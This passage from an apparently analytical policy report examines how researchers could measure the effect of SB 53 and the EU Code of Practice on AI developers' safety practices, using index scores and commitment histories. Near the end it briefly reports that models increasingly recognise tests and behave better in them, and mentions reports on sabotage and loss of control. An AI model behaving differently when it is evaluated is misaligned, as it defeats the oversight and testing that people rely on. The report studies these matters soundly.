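| Developers above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue line | Only those above it owe a safety framework and risk summaries, and face fines | Size, staff and public attention |
| Models above and below the EU's line of 10^25 operations | Only those above it need safety testing, risk management and incident reports | What the models can do |
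| Companies that signed the Code of Practice and Meta, which declined | How a company shows that it complies | Anything peculiar to Meta |
| Full signatories and xAI, which signed one chapter | How a company shows that it meets the transparency and copyright duties | Anything peculiar to xAI |
| US, European and Chinese developers | Home-country law, and possibly coverage by the EU and California | Language and habits of disclosure |

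Comparing frontier developers above and below SB 53's revenue threshold would miss any effect of the law's basic report, because both groups must produce it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report includes details such as a new model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

### Which laws apply to which developers

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The other columns below are less certain. Kodama and Chen say that both the EU and California regulate Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and they cite Meta as an example of a company that must meet the EU obligations without relying on the Code. The remaining entries are judgments based on each company's size and what it has published.

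| Developer | Code of Practice | Heavier EU duties | SB 53's duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Declined | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Signed | Probably | Probably |
| Amazon | Signed | Probably | Uncertain (compute) |
| Mistral | Signed | Probably | Uncertain (compute and revenue) |
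| Alibaba | Not listed | Uncertain (compute) | Uncertain (compute) |
| DeepSeek | Not listed | Uncertain (compute) | Uncertain (compute and revenue) |
| Z.ai | Not listed | Uncertain (compute) | Uncertain (compute and revenue) |

No developer in the table is clearly outside both laws. The three Chinese companies come closest, but they must follow Chinese laws, so comparing them with American companies would estimate the effect of Western laws minus any effect of Chinese ones.

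The European Commission's list of signatories also changes. An earlier copy had 28 full signatories, but eight small organisations have since disappeared from it and one has joined, leaving 21. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline for signing, so a researcher would need dated copies of the list to know who had signed when. Most of the 21 probably have no model in the heavier tier, so the safety chapter matters little to them.

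### Why signatories differ from the rest

Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and their reasons may also affect their safety scores, a problem called selection. A company that already tests its models thoroughly gives up little by signing, so we would expect signatories to score higher even if signing changed nothing.

Difference-in-differences would remove the lead that signatories started with. But safety-minded companies may have been improving faster anyway. If so, the trends were not parallel, and the estimated effect of signing would wrongly include that extra improvement.

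Selection could also work the other way, because some companies may have signed the Code because their safety practices were weak. When the Commission approved the Code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Those benefits are worth most to a company that expects to be investigated or fined.

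The German benchmark *MÖVE* shows how much a gap can depend on who is in each group. Signatories' models averaged 27.6 out of 42 for documentation, against 26.3 for the rest. Nearly all of that lead came from information on use and deployment, where signatories scored 63% and the others 47%. Signatories scored lower on training data, 45% against 51%, probably because more of the non-signatories' models have public weights, and a developer that publishes weights has to document much of the model anyway. The signatories' 18 models came from only four companies (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI), so the averages reflect far fewer independent decisions than the number of models suggests.

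A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the EU obligations. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Kodama and Chen quote them, a non-signatory should explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta could therefore end up doing much of what the Code describes.

If the EU obligations raised every developer's score by 8 points and signing the Code added 1 more, comparing signatories with Meta would give an estimate of 1 point. If extra scrutiny then raised Meta's score by another 2 points, the estimate would be −1, even though the law had improved safety at every company. The comparison can help the Commission decide whether the Code is a useful route to compliance, but it can't show whether the obligations work.

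Scrutiny doesn't depend only on whether a developer has signed the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about their recent safety incidents.

xAI can be in either group, depending on the indicator. For a measure of safety testing it is a signatory, while for a measure of training data disclosure it is not. A researcher should settle this before looking at the scores because, with so few companies, xAI's position can decide the result.

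### Developers just above and just below a threshold

A legal threshold offers a possible way around selection. A company with $520 million in revenue is probably much like one with $480 million, but SB 53 gives the larger one far more duties. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it:

effect at the threshold = expected score just above it − expected score just below it

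Suppose disclosure scores rise gradually with revenue, reach 11 items just below $500 million, and jump to 14 just above it. The 3-item jump is the law's estimated effect. Comparing a $50 million company with a $50 billion one would mix that effect with other differences between small and large companies.

The design needs plenty of cases near the threshold, and here there are hardly any. Revenue matters under SB 53 only for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and there may be only one or two of those with revenue anywhere near $500 million. Even a good estimate would apply only to companies of about that size and would be of little use for judging the law's effect on Google or OpenAI.

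Researchers also have to know which side of the threshold each case is on. For compute, outsiders often have to estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10^24 operations on 15 trillion tokens, just under the EU threshold, and 1.08 × 10^25 on 18 trillion, just over it. An outsider would need to know both numbers to within a few per cent to classify such a model. But according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic model information, a category that includes model size. In *MÖVE*, signatories' models received under 6% of the available points for compute and energy.

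The design also fails if companies can choose their side of the threshold. A developer that plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 to avoid the heavier EU duties. Models just below the threshold would then come disproportionately from companies avoiding those duties, and a gap in safety scores might reflect that difference between companies rather than the effect of the law. Researchers with more data check for this by looking for an unusual cluster of cases just below the threshold. Here, even the regulator relies on developers' own compute figures to apply the most demanding duties. An open letter that Uuk summarises therefore calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those figures.

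Revenue is harder to manipulate. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which it defines by control (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), so a large company can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI lab into a small subsidiary. The revenue of an investor that doesn't control the developer isn't counted, so a start-up with a very rich backer can fall below the threshold. Such a start-up may have little in common with the other companies there.

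Comparing developers just above and below a threshold also requires that nothing else change at that threshold. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 took its figure of 10^26 operations from a since-rescinded executive order by President Biden, so some developers may have been preparing for a rule at that number before California had one. From 2027, New York and Illinois will also use California's thresholds, and a jump there would show the combined effect of three laws. The thresholds may also move, since a state department has to recommend every year whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

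It is more practical to follow a company as it crosses SB 53's revenue threshold. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties on 1 January 2027. Researchers could compare its documents before and after that date with those of a similar company that had crossed earlier. New York's law takes effect on the same day, however, so the two laws' effects would be hard to separate. A company that crosses in 2027 and takes on the duties in 2028 would be a better case, at least outside Illinois, where audits begin that January.

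The EU's start date creates another threshold, because a model released on 1 August 2025 has two more years to comply than one released a day later. But companies choose their release dates, and a rush of releases in late July would have suggested that some were avoiding the duties. OpenAI evidently didn't rush to release its GPT-OSS models before the start date, since it released them a few days after.

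### Testing the comparison on the AI Safety Index

The best available scores for comparing the same developers over time are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collects public documents, news reports, test results and companies' answers to a survey. Independent experts then grade each company from A+ to F in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and are free to weight the indicators within a domain differently. The institute converts the grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains.

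In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The table also gives scores from the two 2025 editions, the summer *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change, summer to summer |
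|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | – |

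The editions' dates are convenient because they fall at different stages of the two laws. The experts finished grading for the Summer 2025 edition on 9 July 2025, one day before the Commission published the Code. By the Winter 2025 edition, the EU obligations applied and Newsom had signed SB 53. By the Summer 2026 edition, SB 53 was in effect, but the EU couldn't yet issue fines.

In Summer 2026, the three full signatories of the Code that appear in all three editions (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) averaged 1.43 points more than Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which haven't signed. The gap was already 1.48 points in Summer 2025, before companies could sign the Code, so the 2026 gap alone doesn't show that the Code had an effect.

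Without xAI, the difference-in-differences estimate is 1.43 − 1.48, or about −0.06 (from unrounded figures). xAI signed the safety chapter, and if we count it as a signatory for that reason, the estimate becomes −0.24. It becomes +0.14 if we count xAI as a non-signatory. Whether signing appears to harm safety or improve it therefore depends on how we classify one company.

The trends may not have been parallel anyway. Before the EU obligations applied, the Future of Life Institute reported in the Summer 2025 edition that the gap between companies was widening, as a few motivated ones adopted stronger controls and others neglected the basics. If that had continued, signatories would have pulled further ahead even without the Code.

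For SB 53, we could compare the five American companies with the three Chinese ones between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. The American scores fell by 0.08 on average and the Chinese scores by 0.30, which gives an estimated effect of +0.22 for SB 53. But between the two 2025 editions, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the only Chinese companies with a full record, had gained 0.58 on average, while the American companies had gained 0.11. The Winter 2025 edition was the first to give graders an explanation of Chinese regulation, which the institute added to make the grading fairer. If that raised the Chinese scores for one edition, part of the later fall may be a return to their usual level. Over the whole year, the American companies gained 0.03 on average and Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.18, which makes the estimate negative.

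Individual developers' changes don't match their legal exposure either. Meta refused to sign the Code and tied with Z.ai for the largest gain. It is still subject to the EU obligations and probably to SB 53, so either law could have contributed to its gain. xAI has much the same legal exposure but had by far the largest fall.

The survey may be a simpler explanation for both. Meta answered it in 2026 after ignoring it in both 2025 editions, while xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began. Answering is itself an indicator, and the answers provide evidence on matters that companies rarely publish information about, such as whistleblowing. Since the Winter 2025 edition, xAI's grade has fallen from C to D for information sharing and from D to F for governance. We would expect a missing survey to lower grades most in those two domains, although xAI's practices may also have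 deteriorated.

Mistral's last place in the index is weak evidence about the effect of the EU rules. The Future of Life Institute calls it "European dissonance" that the leading company from a region with strong AI rules scored worst, but the EU obligations depend on where a company sells its models, so they also apply to OpenAI's models in Europe. Mistral was also new to the index in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether it has improved or worsened since the obligations began. It got an F for safety frameworks partly because it hasn't published one. The Code, unlike SB 53, doesn't require developers to publish the whole framework, so Mistral could have a complete one that the graders never saw. This difference favors the American companies in an index based mainly on public documents.

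The five companies with their own published frameworks in 2026 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are also the five that SB 53 definitely or probably covers. The law may not explain this match, because the same five were already the only ones with a grade above F for their frameworks in Summer 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed the bill.

### What changed in the index itself

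| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Experts | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Some of these changes affect signatories and non-signatories differently. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) made signing the Code one of its indicators, so signing can now raise a company's score even if the company changes nothing else. The indicator is one of ten in one of six domains. If the experts weighted the ten equally, full marks instead of none would add 4 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. That is larger in size than the −0.06 we found for signing. Researchers using the index to study the Code would first have to remove this indicator.

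In the same edition, the institute dropped two security tests, added a set of safety benchmarks and began showing graders which parts of the Code were relevant to each domain. In 2026 it added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and expanded the legal background to cover SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. It tells graders not to treat the laws as a marking scheme, but an expert who has just read what SB 53 requires might give developers more credit for doing it than one who graded a year earlier.

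Only four of the six experts from Summer 2025 were still on the panel a year later. Replacing one of a domain's three graders with someone a full grade stricter lowers the domain score by a third of a point and the overall score by about 0.06. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't restrict the comparison to experts who served both times. Having one panel grade the evidence from all three editions, in random order and with the dates removed, would solve much of this problem, though experts might still recognise the models.

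The index also reflects its publisher's views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another is how the company lobbies on AI safety laws. Both are reasonable for a campaigning organisation to track, but a company that complied fully with SB 53 could still lose points for opposing it.

### Comparing indicators within the same companies

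Many of these problems affect all of a company's scores. A company that stops answering surveys loses points in several domains, and a safety-minded company may improve in every domain. A triple difference is meant to remove such influences by adding an indicator that the law doesn't affect. For SB 53, that could be how well a company protects users' privacy.

| Invented change in score | Safety framework | Privacy | Framework minus privacy |
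|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under SB 53 | +12 | +7 | 5 |
| Other developers | +6 | +4 | 2 |
| Difference | 6 | 3 | **3** |

Ordinary difference-in-differences estimates that the law raised framework scores by 6 points. But developers under SB 53 also improved by 3 points more than the others on privacy, which the law doesn't regulate. If that reflects a general tendency to improve faster, the law's effect on frameworks is only 3 points, which is the triple-difference estimate. The triple difference requires that, without the law, the gap between framework and privacy scores would have changed by the same amount in both groups, even if their framework scores alone would not have followed parallel trends.

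The triple difference can mislead if the law also affects the indicator that was assumed to be unaffected. If a developer moved two lawyers from privacy to its safety framework and its privacy score fell as a result, the triple difference would add that drop to the estimated benefit of SB 53. If work on the framework made the whole company more careful, including about privacy, the estimate would be too small. The extra subtraction also adds noise. When the four changes have independent random errors of the same size, the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide as for ordinary difference-in-differences.

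The AI Safety Index has domains that could play these roles. SB 53 requires safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address companies' strategies for existential risk. The table converts the index's letter grades to numbers and shows the average change from the Winter 2025 edition to the Summer 2026 edition.

| Average change | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Frameworks minus existential safety |
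|---|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | +0.04 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| Three Chinese companies | +0.23 | 0.00 | +0.23 |
| American minus Chinese | −0.19 | +0.12 | **−0.31** |

Most of this result comes from Alibaba, whose grade for frameworks rose from F to D−. Alibaba still had no published framework, but the graders gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. The step from F to D− also counts for 0.7 points, about twice as much as any other step on the scale. Taken literally, the full estimate would mean that SB 53 made frameworks worse by about one grade step, for example from C+ to C, but without Alibaba it shrinks to −0.08.

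Existential safety is also a poor comparison because five of the eight companies had an F in both editions, so their grades couldn't fall however much their work deteriorated. The domain also includes companies' internal monitoring of their models, which overlaps with SB 53's rules on loss of control. A useful comparison indicator must be able to rise or fall and should overlap with the law as little as possible.

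Detailed checklists are more promising than broad grades. *MÖVE* can't provide an untouched indicator, because all its criteria come from the AI Act. In the transparency index from Wan and colleagues, the questions on computing power could serve as the untouched indicator and those on training data as the affected one. A researcher could compare changes on the two sets of questions at companies that sell in the EU and at companies that don't, if enough companies outside the EU market took part.

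A triple difference still can't remove an influence that acts on the same indicators at the same companies as the law does. For example, most large American developers had promised to publish safety frameworks well before California required them to.

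## How can a law's effect be told apart from voluntary commitments?

SB 53 mandated practices that the leading developers had already followed voluntarily for more than two years. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any developer. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

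In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025.

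The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) state that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. A researcher who counted frameworks in 2022 and again in 2026 would see the number rise from zero to about a dozen, but should not credit that rise to SB 53's duties, because METR's twelve developers had all published before those duties began.

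According to the same finding, not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient", so the law's effect may be on how reliably developers do what they had promised. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment by delaying the safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, but only two of the five said they had put most of their framework into practice.

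Suppose that before SB 53, a developer published seven of ten safety reports by the day the model was released, and that once the law required it, the developer published ten out of ten by that day. An indicator that records only whether the company publishes such reports would show no change, while a count of reports published on time would rise from seven to ten.

### Did the practice lead to the law, or the law to the practice?

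There are two ways to draw the causes, and they call for opposite treatment of the same data. In the first, developers wrote frameworks for their own reasons, legislators copied the idea, and the developers went on improving their documents as they would have done anyway:

law ← voluntary practice → indicator

Voluntary practice is a confounder if it led to both the law and the better documents. A researcher should then adjust for that earlier practice, for example by comparing developers whose frameworks were equally thorough before the law.

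In the second, developers wrote or improved their frameworks because they expected a law:

expected law → voluntary practice → indicator

Here the practice is a mediator, a step through which the law has its effect, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

The invented developer whose disclosures rose from 8 checklist items to 14 shows the difference. Suppose that 4 of the 6 new items came with a voluntary policy in 2025, and that the law's start in 2026 caused the other 2. A researcher who sets the voluntary items aside will estimate an effect of 2. That is correct if the company would have adopted the policy anyway. If it adopted the policy only because it expected the law, the true effect is 6. In general,

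effect = 2 + 4p

where p is the share of the voluntary items that the developer would not have added without the prospect of a law. If p is a half, the effect is 4. The scores are the same whatever p is, so a researcher has to estimate it from evidence about why the company acted.

Defining the effect precisely removes some of the difficulty. If the question is what changed because Newsom signed SB 53 instead of vetoing it, a researcher can safely adjust for anything a developer did before the signing on 29 September 2025, because it would have been the same under a veto. Anything the developer did afterwards may be a result of the signing, so adjusting for it could hide the effect. If the question is whether years of pressure for regulation made developers more careful, there is no such cut-off date, and even policies from 2023 could be part of the effect.

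### Evidence that practice shaped the law

The order of events supports the view that SB 53 formalized existing voluntary commitments, since Anthropic's policy came out two years before Newsom signed the bill. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic has a motive to stress this continuity, because a law modelled on its own policy would require little change from Anthropic while binding its rivals, but the dates of the documents can be checked without relying on its account.

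Legislators also dropped duties that went well beyond existing practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the heaviest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A California State Assembly committee's July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final text left them out. If bills that demand more change are less likely to pass, the laws available for study will tend to be those with the smallest effects. A small measured effect of SB 53 would then be weak evidence about what a stricter law could do.

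### Evidence that expected laws shaped the practice

Regulation has been expected ever since the first frameworks appeared. In 2023, according to CSIS, the EU was already changing its draft AI Act to cover generative models, and OpenAI was openly calling for licences for the most powerful ones. The companies that made promises to the White House that year intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they evidently thought such regulations were possible.

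In California, SB 1047 would have made safety protocols compulsory. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but he wrote in his veto message that safety protocols "must be adopted", and he then convened a working group whose recommendations SB 53 set out to implement. From that point, developers had good reason to expect some such duty.

Publication dates alone can mislead. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework in February 2025, and Meta published its first framework the same month. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris that month, which explains the timing better than anticipation of the EU obligations that began six months later. The prospect of regulation may still have contributed to the Seoul promise, since CSIS thinks it probably came out of negotiations between governments and companies.

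Wording can be a better clue. METR (2025) published a template framework drawn mainly from the Code of Practice. An older version used the Code's third draft, so people were writing sample text before the Code was final. One of the template's headings is "Risk acceptance determination", the step where a developer decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Similar language appears in Google DeepMind (2025), a September announcement, and a nearly identical heading appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both laws. The shared wording suggests a common origin in the Code, although the companies could also have taken it from general risk management standards.

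Content that a company seems unenthusiastic about is a stronger clue that a law had an effect. CSIS notes that the EU rules cover large-scale manipulation, which it doesn't list among the risks in the American state bills. OpenAI's document has a section on harmful manipulation, but the company calls its approach exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That section probably exists because of the EU rules.

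Anthropic's descriptions of its Frontier Compliance Framework follow a similar pattern. In December 2025, Anthropic presented the framework as its response to SB 53, and its summary of the risks covered did not mention manipulation. By late July 2026, shortly before EU fines became possible, Anthropic had added manipulation to the list.

Company practice and law can also influence each other. Anthropic (2026) writes that it had hoped from the start that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform AI laws. A company that publishes a policy partly to influence future laws is responding to the prospect of regulation and also changing what that regulation will contain. CSIS calls this process a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies.

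Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, could result from either a law or a voluntary commitment. In February 2026 the company committed to publishing a report every three to six months assessing the overall risk from its models. SB 53 had just begun to require large developers to submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Williams and Freund find the contents of the Risk Reports broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the Code call for.

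All this suggests that the law prompted the reports, but Anthropic traces them to a similar report from May 2025, four months before the law was signed. According to its version history, Anthropic had also promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to write reports on the risk of sabotage by more capable models. My best guess is that Anthropic would have published some such reports anyway and that the legal duty made it easier to produce them regularly, which would put p far from both 0 and 1.

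### When voluntary pledges weaken

So far, the voluntary practice in these examples has been improving. In 2026 some of it went the other way.

On 24 February, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which drops the company's earlier commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The new version also turns some former commitments, such as security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

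The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that several of the graders share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The retreat began before SB 53. The institute objects that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

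A coder's estimate of how much Anthropic gave up depends on how closely they read the old text. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. A coder who missed the footnote would record a larger loss than one who read it, because the promise had always been conditional. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they stress that it did not lower its existing safeguards.

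Some commitments became stronger in the same months. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, reports that the company raised its security standard in April 2026 and began tracking some risks earlier. That month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. But commitments weakened often enough, including in Zhu's comparison of framework versions, that we can't assume voluntary practice would have stayed the same without a law.

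Anthropic had warned of this when it endorsed SB 53, saying that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. If it was right, SB 53 could be useful even while the indicators fall. Suppose three developers would all weaken their commitments without a law, and the law sets a minimum of 9 checklist items. (SB 53 has no such numerical minimum, but it makes the example simpler.)

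| Items committed to | 2025 | 2026 without the law | 2026 with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Developer B | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Developer C | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| **Average** | **12** | **8** | **10** |

The law raises the average score by 2 items, because the average falls by 2 when it would otherwise have fallen by 4. A before-and-after comparison shows only the fall of 2, so the law looks useless or harmful. The whole gain comes from developer C, whose score stays the same but would have fallen without the law. No developer's score rises, so a researcher who looked for developers that had improved would miss the effect.

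A legal minimum can also lead the best developers to do less, as may have happened when Microsoft replaced its six-monthly review with a yearly one. If developer A treated the minimum as a target and dropped to 9 items, the law would still add 6 items at C but would remove 3 at A, so the average effect would be only 1 item.

The changes in 2026 are consistent with the law slowing a decline in voluntary commitments, but they don't prove that it did. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, while four of the five had weakened their pledges to pause. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, but not to promise to pause. We would expect this pattern if the law supported the parts of a framework that it covers and left the rest to competition. But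 we might see the same pattern without any law, because adding detail to a document is much easier than pausing.

If developers tighten their policies when they expect regulation, they may also loosen them when they expect regulation to fail. Anthropic lists "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for restructuring its policy. CSIS reports that an executive order by President Trump in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A study of early 2026 could therefore find a smaller effect than the same law would have if companies expected it to last.

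### One company, two frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a voluntary framework and a separate one for legal compliance. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and its Responsible Scaling Policy still describes what the company considers best practice.

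OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. This is OpenAI's official safety framework for California, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller document that outsiders can't read. OpenAI (2026) says that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's commitments are therefore spread over three documents.

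A researcher who scores only the voluntary document can wrongly conclude that a company dropped a risk when it moved that risk to another document. The table compares the risks that Anthropic's two frameworks cover, based on the company's summaries and on Williams and Freund's account of the changes.

| Risk | Voluntary policy in 2025 | Voluntary policy in July 2026 | Compliance framework in July 2026 |
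|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment only | No | Yes |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Not as a separate category | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Not in the company's summary |

The voluntary policy covered three of the six risks in both 2025 and July 2026, but between those dates it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added sabotage. A scorer who read only that policy would report one loss and no overall progress. The two documents together cover all six risks, so a scorer who read both would report three gains and no losses.

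The compliance framework already covered radiological, nuclear and cyber risks in December 2025, two months before the voluntary policy dropped them. Anthropic's public commitments as a whole therefore still covered these risks after the February revision. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal in the new policy and suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Another possible reason is that the voluntary policy no longer had to cover everything. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and will meet differing legal requirements through separate documents.

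A commitment can become stronger when it moves from a developer's voluntary policy to its compliance document, because SB 53 makes the promises in the compliance document binding. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy probably isn't binding in the same way, although the law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for leaving room to adjust requirements when competitors do less. But OpenAI says in its compliance document that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, but a study that scored only the Preparedness Framework would miss this firmer rule.

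Enforceability also gives companies a reason to separate the two documents, because they can keep ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them is less likely to be illegal. The companies point to differences in definitions, which may also be a reason. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning instead of SB 53's thresholds for deaths and damage, and OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

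In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI did not have a separate compliance document at the time. One followed less than four months later, but there is no public evidence that the dispute prompted it.

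Google DeepMind has kept a single framework. The post on version 3.1 welcomes this because its author considers separate compliance documents unnecessary. Developers are harder to compare, however, when Anthropic and OpenAI spread their commitments across more than one document. Scoring one document per company would give Google credit for all its commitments, but Anthropic and OpenAI for only some of theirs. When Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy, they could choose the more comprehensive document, but since the February revision each of the two contains something the other lacks.

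A fairer method is to pool all of a developer's public commitments, count duplicates once, and record which document contains each one and whether the law makes it binding. Zhu's coding already helps by marking commitments that moved to another document. Pooling can still overstate how much a developer's practices changed. Anthropic says that much of its compliance framework reflects what it has done for years, so some of the apparent gains from that document may be existing practices it had never put in a framework.

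## How can a law's effect be told apart from fast capability change?

Developers revise their safety frameworks about once a year on average but replace their models much more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. By 9 November the company had introduced three more Mythos models, all while SB 53 was in force. A law that takes effect in such a year coincides with a large rise in capability, which confounds almost every safety indicator.

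In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Capabilities have kept growing since. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise on biological threats. Graders estimated that the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 8.4 days.

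### How more able models move an indicator

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives three reasons why more capable models can do more harm: they cause more damage when they act on a bad intention, they choose complicated methods that people find hard to follow, and their users have an incentive to supervise them less.

People also use these models far more than they used to. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If use grows tenfold and the risk per use stays the same, we should expect ten times as many incidents.

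Finally, rising capability changes what a test measures. Tasks that used to separate strong models from weak ones become too easy. A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. Bengio and colleagues write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

| Route | Incident counts | Test scores | Length of system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
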